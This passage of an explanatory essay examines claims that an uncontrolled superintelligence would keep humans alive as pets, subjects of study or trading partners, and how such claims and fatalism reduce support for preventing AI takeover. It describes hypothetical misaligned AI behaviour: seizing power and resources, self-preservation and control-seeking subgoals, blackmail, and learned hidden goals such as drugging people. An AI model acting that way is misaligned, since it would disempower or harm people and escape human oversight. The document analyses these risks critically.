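# Claims that superintelligent AI would keep humans around, and their effect on perceived AI risk

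## What the claims are and how they bear on AI risk

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. No such system exists yet, and much of the worry about building one is that developers might fail to control it. It might pursue aims they did not intend and would reject, and go on to gain effectively all power over the world. Some people respond that even a superintelligence nobody controls would keep humans alive as pets, in a reserve, as an object of study or as trading partners. Other people accept the worry and conclude that AI will take over no matter what anyone does, so humanity should plan for life under it.

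A listener who believes either the cheerful message or the grim one has less reason to support work to prevent a takeover.

### Takeover and extinction

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A program that beats everyone at chess does not meet this definition, nor does one that passes every examination but could not run a company or a war.

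The usual story of how humans might lose control of a superintelligent AI starts with a machine slightly better than its makers at designing AI. It designs a better machine, which designs a better one, and so on. Sparrow explains that this loop could run quickly, perhaps before anyone could interrupt it, because an AI's intelligence probably lies mostly in its software.

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. It can harm people without hating them. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine built to manufacture paperclips uses people as raw material because nothing in the goal its builders gave it ruled that out. An AI takeover occurs when misaligned AI gains effectively all power over the world, whether or not humans survive.

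A takeover is a change in who holds power, whereas extinction is the death of every human being. People often confuse the two, partly because both happen in the paperclip story, but either could happen without the other. If a terrorist used a perfectly obedient AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone, humanity would be extinct and no AI would have taken over. An AI could also take over and leave humans alive but disempowered, with no say in what happens to them or to the future. Disempowered humans might live comfortably, as in a well-stocked reserve, or miserably, as in a labour camp.

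The two events can also happen at different times. An AI might have no reason to kill anyone in the year it takes over but acquire one later, when humans could do nothing about it. The claim that humans would survive the takeover is therefore weaker than the claim that they would survive in the long term, and people who offer reassurance usually need the stronger claim.

### The claims

A survival claim is any claim that a superintelligence outside human control would keep humans alive. People who think superintelligence is impossible, or who expect developers to succeed in giving AI the aims they want, don't need a survival claim to be calm about AI. Someone who makes one can concede that superintelligence is coming, that nobody will control it, and that it will end up in charge, and still see no great cause for alarm. This makes survival claims a useful fallback for skeptics about AI risk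 and for accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible and oppose measures that slow it.

The survival claims come in three main kinds:

- **Interest or affection.** The AI would want humans around, much as people want pets, wildlife or research subjects around. Elon Musk's version is that a curious AI would find a world with humans in it more interesting than a world without them.
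- **Trade.** The AI would do better by dealing with humans than by destroying them. The reasoning rests on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.
- **A little care.** Keeping humans alive would cost a superintelligence so small a share of its resources that it would do so if it cared about them even slightly.

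The claims differ in the motives the AI would need. The argument from interest or affection requires a fairly specific taste for humans. The trade argument requires only self-interest, and the argument from a little care requires a very small amount of goodwill.

The economic reasoning is older than the debate about AI takeover. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made a notorious prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, found that Simon still expected people to stay employed, because comparative advantage would leave them the jobs that involve handling rough physical surroundings or dealing with others face to face. Simon was writing about an economy in which humans own the machines, and his reasoning may not carry over to one in which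 the machines own everything.

Fatalism is the belief that AI takeover will happen whatever anyone does. Sparrow noticed a milder view among writers on superintelligence, many of whom seem to believe that anything that can be invented will be invented, and that trying to stop AI development is therefore pointless. This view is only about whether people will build superintelligence. Someone who holds it can still think, unlike a fatalist about takeover, that research done beforehand could determine a superintelligence's goals and so whether it takes over.

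### Minsky's remark about pets

The idea of humans as pets goes back at least to November 1970, when *Life* magazine ran Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970), an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The article quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT, another founder of the field, as saying that once computers got control, humans might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. "If we're lucky," he says, "they might decide to keep us as pets."

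In the article, the line is a warning that life as a pet would be lucky compared with the other outcomes Darrach describes. He has just reported a fear among Minsky and his colleagues that a computer able to program computers would soon lead to one that could design a computer better than itself, and so on without end. He has also asked why nobody would simply pull the plug. Minsky answers that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defences is like cutting off the country's food supply, and that the Russians, about three years behind, would then have the Americans at their mercy. Darrach supposes that a computer in charge of the economy or the nuclear arsenal might, without malice, come to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligations, and writes that it could then destroy the social order or mankind.

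The sentence contains an "if" and a "might", so it does not claim that humans will survive. Dropping those two words is enough to turn a remark about how badly things could go into a fairly comforting forecast of how they will go.

It is uncertain whether Minsky said this. Muehlhauser collected a lot of evidence against Darrach's reporting. According to Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations that the article attributed to him. He most firmly denied another quotation in the article, a forecast that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. In an interview that appeared in a book in 1997, he called that quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the scientists in charge of the robot, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that his team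 was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him, but the article opens with Darrach watching the robot push a block off a platform. Darrach also misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

None of this shows that the pets remark was invented. Muehlhauser does not say whether it was among the quotations Minsky rejected, and he lists as an open question whether anyone still has a copy of the rebuttal. It is safe to say only that Darrach attributed the remark to Minsky in an unreliable article. Later accounts changed the remark or its context. American Heritage (2001) dated a version to 1967, in which computers "won't even keep us as pets" within ten years. Sparrow quotes Darrach's wording accurately but presents it as Minsky's reply to a question about humanity's future relationship with computers, a question that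 Darrach does not record. Sparrow still treats the remark as a warning, and goes further than Minsky did by arguing that even the pets of a kind AI would have lost their freedom.

### What prevention is worth

Prevention is work that lowers the probability of AI takeover, such as alignment research (the attempt to give AI the aims its developers intend), regulation or slower development. How much is a given piece of such work worth? In its simplest form the answer is a product of two factors:

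worth of prevention = (fall in the probability of takeover that the effort buys) × (loss if takeover happens)

The value of an effort to reduce the risk of AI takeover is (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*, where *p*₀ is the probability of takeover without the effort, *p*₁ is the probability with it, and *L* is how much worse the future would be with a takeover than without one. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead still has to weigh this value against the effort's downsides, including any delay in the benefits of AI.

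The value of trying to prevent an AI takeover can be estimated by multiplying how much the effort would lower the probability of takeover by how much would be lost in one. Claims that humans would survive a takeover make the loss seem smaller. According to fatalism, takeover will happen regardless, so no effort can lower its probability. Because the two factors are multiplied, a very small value for either is enough to bring the product close to zero.

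Suppose, using invented numbers, that human extinction counts as a loss of 100 units and running a safety research programme counts as a loss of 1 unit. Three people consider whether to support the programme.

| Listener | Probability of takeover without the programme | Probability with it | Fall | Loss if takeover happens | Worth of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects takeover to mean extinction | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 100 | 5 |
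| Believes a survival claim | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 2 | 0.1 |
| Fatalist | 99% | 98.9% | 0.1 points | 100 | 0.1 |

The listener who expects extinction values the programme at five times its cost and so backs it. The other two turn it down. They put the same value on it, even though the believer in survival thinks takeover is fairly unlikely and would not be so bad, while the fatalist thinks it is nearly certain and would end humanity.

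The programme's value depends on how much it lowers the probability of takeover, so the starting probability alone can mislead. A person who put the chance of takeover at 99% and thought the programme would bring it down to 94% would value it at 5 units, the same as the listener who starts from 20%. Pessimism makes prevention pointless only if the person also believes that nothing would help. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at one in a thousand can credit the programme with a fall of at most a tenth of a percentage point, and so values it almost as little as a fatalist does, for the opposite reason.

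The survival claim does not by itself bring the loss down to the 2 shown in the table. Accepting that humans would live removes the loss from extinction, but the listener has also assigned a very low loss to disempowerment. Someone who was just as sure of survival but thought that permanent disempowerment was 80% as bad as extinction would have a loss of 80 and would value the programme at 4 units, still well above its cost. To show that prevention is worth little, an argument that humans would survive also needs the premise that life under the AI would be nearly as good as the future it replaced. People who make survival claims often leave that premise unstated.

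Someone can also expect the loss to be small without claiming that humans would survive. Darrach ends his article with Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, who hopes that humans and machines will manage without conflict but says that, if he had to choose, his loyalties would go to "intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise". (The warning about Darrach's quotations applies here too.) A person with those loyalties may believe that humans would die out and still see no great loss, provided that the machines carried on. That view rests on a judgment about what matters, whereas a survival claim is a prediction about what an AI would do, which evidence and argument can at least help to assess.

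### Perceived risk and damage limitation

Nobody knows the true values of the two factors, so voters, politicians and researchers act on their own estimates. Perceived risk is how likely and how bad people think a harm is. Perceived efficacy is how strongly people believe a proposed action would work, which determines how much they expect it to reduce the risk. A survival claim lowers perceived risk by making takeover seem less bad, and fatalism lowers perceived efficacy.

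Either message can have this effect whether or not it is true. If a superintelligence really would look after humans well, a listener who comes to believe so has corrected a mistake, and money that would have gone into prevention can be put to better use. If it would not, the listener's support for prevention falls by the same amount, but the danger is unchanged. Only experiments and polls can measure how much an argument persuades people, but they can't show whether it is right about what an AI would do.

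Some fatalists turn to damage limitation, which is work that would make the outcome less bad for humans if AI took over. The value of this work is the probability of takeover multiplied by the reduction in the loss. Suppose a project would cut the loss in the example from 100 to 90. The listener who puts takeover at 20% values it at 2 units, less than half the value the same listener places on prevention. The fatalist, at 99%, values it at 9.9 units, about a hundred times the value the fatalist places on prevention. For someone who really believes that takeover is settled, moving all the money from prevention to damage limitation is sensible.

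Successful damage limitation would also make prevention less valuable, because it would reduce the loss from a takeover. If a project cut the loss only to 90, the research programme would still be worth 4.5 units to the listener who first valued it at 5. If the project cut the loss to 10, the programme would be worth half a unit, which is less than its cost. That would be good news if the project had really made takeover so much less terrible. But if people mistakenly believed that it had, they would drop a programme that was still worth five times its cost.

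## The claim that AI would keep humans out of interest or affection

Elon Musk has given the most developed version of the argument from interest or affection, and he rests it on curiosity rather than fondness.

### Musk's argument from curiosity

Musk was making the argument by April 2023, when he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he planned an AI called TruthGPT, which would try to understand the nature of the universe. He said such an AI would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe" (Fox News, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*). He also compared humans with chimpanzees, which humans could wipe out but choose not to (UnHerd, 2023). That July, he presented his new company, xAI, and said that the safest AI would be a "maximally curious" one. He reasoned that humanity is probably more interesting than all the other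 planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*).

He went into more detail in February 2026, when Collison and Patel interviewed him for the podcast *Cheeky Pint*. (John Collison co-founded the payments company Stripe, and Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster.) In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

1. A superintelligence whose basic aim is to understand the universe will be curious about everything in it.
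2. Humanity is among the most complex things it could study, and part of what there is to learn lies in the future. To find out what becomes of humanity, the AI has to let it carry on.
3. Destroying humanity would gain the AI almost nothing, only a few more robots or solar cells.
4. Destroying humanity would cost the AI information that it could not get back.
5. So the AI would keep humans alive, and would find it more interesting to watch them prosper than to be rid of them.

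The third step is stronger than it may look. Musk says elsewhere in the interview that Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. An AI that left all of Earth's sunlight to humans would give up so little that even mild curiosity might outweigh the loss.

One objection to the fourth step is that a superintelligence could learn what it needed about humans from statistics. The forum post *AI Needs Us?* replies that complex systems often depend on rare events and outliers, and that a model of humanity would have gaps that only real humans could reveal.

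Musk told Patel that "these things are only probabilities" and that trying to give Grok, xAI's chatbot, the mission of understanding the universe is better than not trying. He did not promise that Grok would stick to that mission. His argument is therefore about an AI that somebody has succeeded in making curious. Anyone who wants to use it to play down the danger of misaligned AI also has to assume that an AI would turn out curious in the right way even if its developers had failed to give it the aims they chose.

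### Patel's objections

Patel's first objection was that humans are also trying to understand the universe, but they are not helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that humans have set up protected zones for chimpanzees. When Patel asked whether this was the best that humans could hope for, Musk said that an AI with the right values would care about expanding human civilization. He named Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which highly capable AIs run a society where humans live in comfort, as the closest picture of a good future. The chimpanzee comparison does not support that hope, because humans have kept some chimpanzees alive but have not tried to expand chimpanzee society.

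Patel also doubted that a love of truth brings good values with it. Soviet and Nazi scientists discovered new physics, he said, so a mind can be rigorous about physics without being one that anyone would want to become more powerful. Musk replied that such scientists were stuck in systems they could not escape. He said Nazi Germany put the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun on death row for saying that he wanted to go to the moon and not to make weapons. "But then he helped them, right?" Patel asked. The example supports Patel, because whatever von Braun thought of the regime, his skill at finding out how rockets work did not determine what he would build with it.

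The most important exchange was about whether humans are interesting enough for an AI to keep. Musk said that they are more interesting than rocks. Patel answered that they are less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk replied that a slightly larger number of identical robots would teach the AI little, whereas humans are a different kind of thing. Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million varieties of robots, though he allowed that it might also keep humans on Earth. Musk did not say how much humans would add to such a collection.

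A curious AI deciding what to do with Earth would compare humans with the most interesting thing it could make from the same matter, not with rocks, and nobody knows what that thing is. Patel suggested Musk was "in some sense" a doomer who hoped humans would survive by being interesting. Musk, who doubts that humans can control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves, said he was just being realistic.

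### Who expects care, and who wants to build it in

Musk wants developers to make AI curious, which he predicts will lead it to protect humans. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, made a prediction that does not depend on what developers build. At a conference in Texas in June 2015, he said that robots would be in charge in a few hundred years and that this would turn out well for humans. According to Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*, he reasoned that robots would by then be smart enough to know that "they have to keep nature", of which humans are a part. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* quotes him as saying that robots would "realise they need us". He also said that people want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time. The idea had led him to start feeding his own dog steak and chicken every night, because he believed in treating others as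 he would want to be treated. He had earlier been more worried about AI, and Silicon UK's *Apple Co-Founder Wozniak Predicts AI Will 'Treat Humans As Pets'* (2015) noted that he had signed an open letter calling for safeguards on intelligent machines.

In his first reason, Wozniak infers what a machine would want from what it would know. A robot could fully understand why people protect forests without wanting to protect one. Needing humans would be a better reason to keep them, but the robots would have to need something that they couldn't do or make better themselves.

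Musk used the same image as a warning that year when, according to Snyder, he told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that superintelligent machines would treat humans like "pet Labradors". As with the line Darrach attributed to Minsky, the image of humans as pets can frighten or comfort people depending on who uses it.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, predicts that AI's interest in humans will be temporary. He has worked for decades on artificial curiosity, meaning AI systems that set their own goals and invent their own experiments. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he says that smarter machines will be fascinated by humans until they understand life and civilization. Later they will care more about each other and leave for space, where there is a billion times more sunlight. He also told Fridman, in *Juergen Schmidhuber*,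 that the machines will lose interest in life once they understand it, as anyone loses interest in what they have understood.

Schmidhuber then relies on indifference and distance. He says that humans are smarter than frogs, and there are still lots of frogs. He makes the same point about ants in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Yet he admits to The Hindu that humans have accidentally exterminated a lot of species, many of which they never knew existed. This is a large concession, because one would expect the same accidents from an indifferent superintelligence. He also says that people should be afraid of others when they share the same goals and have to fight over them. An AI that wanted Earth's metal or energy would compete with humans in this way, at least until it had moved elsewhere. *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidhuber,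 2024) describes self-driven AIs going to wherever most of the physical resources are, but the first of them would have to start from Earth.

Schmidhuber argues in one of his papers, and repeats in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed", because many users will give their AIs goals that partly conflict with human ones.

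Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, thinks the danger comes from curiosity. In *Turing Award Winner*, a podcast interview with Peterman, he describes a baby that plays in its crib until it discovers that the green toys make a noise and the yellow ones don't, and only then feels in control and settles down. Pearl sees curiosity as a craving for control over one's surroundings. On this account, a robot born with that craving would find people around it doing things it had not chosen, and nothing would stop it from trying to turn them into its pets. It might blackmail them with what it knew about their private thoughts.

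If Pearl is right, the first step of Musk's argument leads somewhere quite different from the fifth. Pearl does not think developers can leave curiosity out, because he believes an AI needs it to be generally intelligent in the way humans are. A few minutes later, he wonders in an aside whether a just and almighty robot might make a benevolent god, and adds that this is the first time he has thought about it. His worry is older than that idea. The forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* quotes him telling Mackenzie (2023) that however well people program responsibility into this new species, it might decide that it wants to dominate the world.

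Unlike Wozniak and Schmidhuber, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, does not expect a superintelligence to become fond of humans by itself. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that any smart AI will quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. As a remedy, he proposed that developers give AI maternal instincts (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. He thinks most AIs with the instinct would keep it, because a mother who doesn't want her child to die wouldn't want to stop caring about that.

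"If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," Hinton said. According to Entrepreneur, he did not know how to build a maternal instinct into AI but called the work vital. He has put the chance that AI will displace and wipe out humans at 10 to 20 percent. He is calling for developers to prevent that outcome, and his proposal offers no reassurance about what happens if they fail. Someone who hears only that AI will be like a mother may not realize that developers would have to build that instinct into it.

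TechCentral.ie calls the mother metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. The same article quotes Hinton as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because people can fire an assistant but not their mother. That also makes a mistake in building an AI mother very hard to correct.

### Humans as a means to something else

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mainly argue that even an AI that wanted knowledge, beauty or something else humans provide would not keep humans, or at least not in a condition that anyone would want. They also doubt that an AI would want these things. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they write that a chess program wins without feeling any dedication to the game, and that a superintelligence could similarly learn about the world without anything like human curiosity.

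Being a source of what an AI wants does not protect humans if there is a better source. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* gives the example of an AI that cares about symmetry. One could argue that it would treasure humans because their left and right sides match and they make many car wheels. But the atoms in a human body could form something much more symmetrical, and purpose-built factories could turn out symmetrical objects faster than human civilization does.

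Yudkowsky and Soares then concede more to their opponents by supposing that the AI has an odd notion of symmetry by which nothing surpasses a human being. The humans alive today would still not be the most symmetrical humans possible, so the AI could clone the best one or engineer improved ones. It would also have no reason to let them roam freely, since packing them together in farms would take fewer resources and leave room for more of them.

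Hens are in the position that optimists hope humans would be in, because people have no more efficient way to make eggs. Factory farms still put them in awful conditions because that was the cheapest way to get eggs. Breeders also replaced the chickens of a thousand years ago with faster layers, and with meat birds that can grow breasts so large that the birds cannot walk. Farms come under pressure to treat chickens better only because some people care about the birds as well as the eggs. Even the farms may not last, since several companies are trying to make meat without animals.

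The authors apply the same reasoning to truth, which they think sounds safer than symmetry only because it is a nicer word. They argue that humans would be very unlikely to score highest on whatever exact measure of truth-seeking an AI used. They make the same objection to an old proposal by Schmidhuber to give AI the single goal of finding simple explanations. He reasoned that humans would then be its natural allies because they make science and art.

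This is a strong reply to the claim that curiosity would make humans precious, but it does not fully answer Musk's third step. An AI could have better things to study and still leave humans alone if it gained almost nothing by removing them. But the symmetry example removes curiosity as a reason to keep them. If the AI can satisfy its curiosity better without humans, even a tiny gain is enough reason to remove them.

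In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) observes that plenty of scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. He suggests that a curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing, and assign half of humanity to each so that it had a control group. It might study flourishing for a while and then move on, as scientists did when they built colonies of contented rats and then went back to timing how long rats swim before they drown. Or it might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and run simulations from then on.

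*AI Needs Us?* answers the last possibility by arguing that simulations built from a few thousand people would miss rare cases. But this gives the AI a reason to keep a supply of humans for checking its models, much as a laboratory keeps animals. The argument also weakens as the models improve.

### Training an AI to be curious

All of this assumes that xAI could produce a maximally curious AI. Alexander thinks it couldn't, because of how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, they reward some behavior and punish other behavior, and the AI comes to pursue one of the many different aims that can fit that pattern.

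Suppose, he says, that xAI rewards its AI whenever it does something that looks curious. The AI uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test. It may still have learned an aim that would not have shown up in training. If it values knowing the position of every atom in the solar system, it might one day destroy the solar system, because an empty one is easy to know completely. If it is curious only about things that already exist, it might forbid people to have children. If it equates interest with mathematical complexity, it would rate random noise above human beings.

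Alexander accepts that every AI company has this problem. Hinton's motherly AIs would have it too, because an AI that behaved like a devoted parent throughout its training might have learned to keep people looking contented, which it could do by drugging them. Alexander has some sympathy with Musk's reason for choosing curiosity, that anyone programming morality into an AI has to ask whose morality to use. But he thinks developers should first aim for an AI that follows orders. Musk could order such an AI to be curious and still tell it to stop if it began cutting people up, which he could not do if curiosity were its basic aim.

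### How many humans, and how free

In Musk's own example, the chimpanzee reserve, the keepers decide where the reserve ends and how many animals it can hold. A reserve shows only that its keepers want the species to continue, which takes far fewer animals than there would otherwise be. *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, an essay addressed to a future AI, likewise says that some of the usual arguments for preserving humans are good reasons to keep some of them, but not to keep anything near the present number.

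The horse population fell by upwards of 80 percent from its peak around 1910, according to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, also by Yudkowsky and Soares. The same fall among eight billion humans would leave at most 1.6 billion. People sometimes cite the horses that survived into the age of cars as proof that a species can outlive its usefulness, but those horses were either still useful or had owners who loved horses. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that there would be even fewer if people could buy artificial horses that were cheaper and more fun to ride. Owners can also shrink a population without killing any animals by not letting them breed, and people who keep pets and cattle routinely decide whether their animals breed.

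The humans who remained might live well, but only on the AI's terms. Sparrow argues that kindness would not make them free, drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that freedom requires a certain equality. On this view, someone who has the power to interfere in your choices without regard to your interests dominates you, even if they never use it. Wozniak's dog started getting steak because of an idea Wozniak had, and it would have had no say if he had changed his mind a week later.

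The AI would have to care about humans themselves, including whether they live, how they are doing and what they want, for the argument to deliver what its listeners probably hope for. It would have to "care about us at least a little", as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, though how little would be enough is a separate question. Such an AI would not need to find humans interesting, just as parents don't need to find their children interesting to keep feeding them. Musk's own plans for Grok seem to include this kind of care. When Patel asked him about the best case for humans, Musk said he would tell Grok, "that's your daddy", and remind it to expand human consciousness. This appeals to loyalty, and an AI that was only curious would have no reason to respond to it.

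## The claim that AI would trade with humans

An AI that cared nothing about humans might still profit from dealing with them. People who expect this usually appeal to comparative advantage. David Ricardo, an English economist of the early nineteenth century, used that principle to explain why England and Portugal would both do well to exchange cloth for wine, even though Portugal needed less labor to make both. The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* replaces the two countries with a human and an AI, both of whom want hamburgers and cat videos. They need very different amounts of energy to make them:

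| | One hamburger | One cat video | Hamburgers given up to make one video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules | 1 |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules | 4 |

The AI is far better than the human at making both hamburgers and videos. But each video the AI makes uses energy that could have gone into four hamburgers, whereas the human gives up only one hamburger per video. The human therefore has a comparative advantage in videos.

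Suppose the human makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The human has spent 10,000 joules to get two hamburgers that would have taken the human 20,000 joules to make. The AI has spent 10 joules on the hamburgers and received a video that would have taken it 20 joules to make. Both would be better off at any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers per video.

The size of the gap in ability doesn't change this. If the AI became a million times more efficient at both tasks, it would still give up four hamburgers for every video, and the same trade would still benefit both sides. Some people understandably take this as a reason to trust even a very powerful AI.

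### Taking instead of trading

The AI saves 10 joules on the deal. If it took the human's 10,000 joules instead, it would gain 1,000 times as much, enough to make 500 videos of its own. A more capable AI would have even more reason to steal. If it were a million times more efficient, trading would save it 0.00001 joules, but stealing would still gain it 10,000.

The post describes a universe that will last only one day, in which a human can make a hundred videos. It says that the AI would try to seize the human's energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. At those odds, the AI could expect to gain enough energy for one video, so the figure assumes that an attempt uses no more energy than that. If a failed attempt would instead end all trade, the AI would be risking the 1,000 joules it could save on a hundred trades for a chance at a million joules, and it would still attack at any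 odds better than one in a thousand.

In ordinary business, the prospect of future deals gives people a reason to behave well. That prospect would do little to restrain this AI, because a longer future would increase what the AI could steal as much as what it could save by trading.

Powerful countries often trade with weak ones that they could invade. The post explains that hardly any country is better than another at everything, and certainly not by as much as a superintelligence would outperform humans. Much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, and an invader would need time and effort to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. War would also damage the invader, and its leaders would need support from their own elites and public. A superintelligence that could build its own robots and factories would have few of these reasons to avoid using force.

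### Sunlight and horses

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) answers a claim he says is common among accelerationists, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. If they surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, he argues, they would lose only the tiny share of its output that Musk mentioned by leaving a gap for the light that falls on Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to hand it over.

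Yudkowsky says his point is that people don't give up even tiny parts of their wealth for a goal they have no interest in, not that Arnault never does any good. Even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could pay for fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that to spend $77 on.

Yudkowsky compares humans buying Earth's sunlight from a superintelligence to getting the $77 by selling Arnault a cookie. The cookie would have to be worth more than $77 to Arnault, and he would have to be unable to get one more cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, humans would have to use the sunlight to make something that the superintelligence valued more than anything it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could.

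He allows that a superintelligence that cared about humans would spare them, but says the size of the solar system would then hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He complains that people who lose the argument about sunlight switch to saying that AI will love humans as parents do. He expects that if he had argued against parental love first, someone would have told him that the AI's love didn't matter because the solar system is so large.

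The essay points out that comparative advantage didn't stop people from sending horses to glue factories after cars arrived, or Europeans from taking the Native Americans' land. Yudkowsky says that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labor goes on existing, but that a horse's labor is not always worth the hay it needs to live.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a later forum post, accepts his conclusion but argues that his examples may confuse people about the theory. Ricardo's model compares trading with living on one's own, so anyone who would lose by a trade can refuse it and support themselves. Horses could not refuse, and they never traded with their owners. The post imagines an evil double of Ricardo, in whose model the dictator of England conquers Portugal and tells everyone there what to make, and people who don't trade die. The dictator would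 still want to assign workers to wine or cloth efficiently, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what he wanted for them.

This objection goes further than the one about the cookie. Even if humans were better than a superintelligence at making something it wanted, the superintelligence could probably force them to make it without paying them.

The Native American example also shows that real trade may not protect the weaker side. Colonists bought furs and deerskins on a large scale, and wampum (shell beads) was legal currency in Massachusetts for a time. Both sides gained from much of this trade, but the colonists still took most of the land.

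### What humans would need

For trade to keep humans alive, the AI would have to respect their property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) argue that, as things stand, each side's best strategy will be to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though the conflict would leave both much worse off. To secure peace, they propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. In the abstract, they predict that humans and AIs would then make many small deals over a long period and would have far more to gain from these than from war. They say a right not to be needlessly harmed would have little effect because, unlike property and contracts, it would give an AI nothing to lose by breaking off relations.

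This might work with AIs that still needed human labor and could not be sure of winning a war, but it seems much less likely to work with a superintelligence. With the numbers in the joule example, a war that the AI was certain to win would have to use up or destroy more than 99.9 percent of the energy at stake for trade to be the better choice. Property rights also need someone to enforce them, and the AI would have that role after a takeover.

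In a forum discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a commenter asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The respondent said this depends on whether humans can keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. The respondent also mentioned cost disease, the tendency of a society to spend a growing share of its income on things that have not become cheaper to produce. So if AIs made almost everything cheap, whatever still needed a human might become expensive, but only if AIs or people with money wanted it.

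Even with secure property, trade has to be worth the trouble of arranging it. People often dismiss trade with AI by saying that humans don't trade with ants, but Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks they are wrong about why. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning pipes, chasing other insects off crops and carrying glue into cracks, and nobody can force them to do it. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day and might work for about $5 worth of food. At that price, it could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria for less than a human cleaner would charge.

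Grace says that people don't hire ants because people can't tell ants what they want done or what they would offer in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise made five minutes ago. AI will be able to talk to humans, so communication will not be an obstacle. The two sides also wouldn't need to share many ideas to trade. Being able to tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would save people trouble and save the ants' lives.

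Grace's argument shows that weakness alone does not make a creature useless, so ants are a poor example for someone who thinks that a vast difference in power rules out trade. But she concedes that ants can do things that humans can't, and that AI systems will at some point probably be able to do everything humans do. Humans would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans who could communicate with them. Her simplest bargain also leaves the ants no better off than if people had never bothered them. It helps them only because the alternative is death, so it is closer to the world of Ricardo's evil double than to Ricardo's.

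Hiring people could also take an AI more effort than it saves, even if they can communicate. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, the blogger Steve Newman says that an AI could do many jobs in less time than it would take to explain them to a person, let alone find the person and agree on a price. Humans would also do worse work, which matters when a job uses something valuable. Few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate. The jobs at which people could still earn a living might also change faster than people could retrain.

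Those who did find work would also have to earn enough to live on. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects that the principle implies only that some human labor will keep some value, not how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will receive the gains. Suppose, in the joule example, that the human owns no energy and has to buy it from the AI. Making a video takes the human 10,000 joules, but the AI will never give more than 20 joules for one, because it can make its own for that. The human would starve trying to live on making videos, despite having a comparative advantage in them.

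A human who owns energy can do much better by selling it than by working. The AI could buy the 10,000 joules for 1,000 hamburgers, use 5,000 joules to make them, and keep the other 5,000. The human would have 1,000 hamburgers instead of two. If property were secure, owners of energy could become rich without doing anything the AI needed them for. But the AI could also gain that energy by robbing them.

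Humans need land and water to grow food, and an AI might want them for something else. Even if it stole nothing, it could outbid people who had to buy or rent what they needed. So humans would keep access to enough land and water only if they owned it, the AI had no better use for it, or someone limited how much the AI could buy.

### Jobs in an economy that humans own

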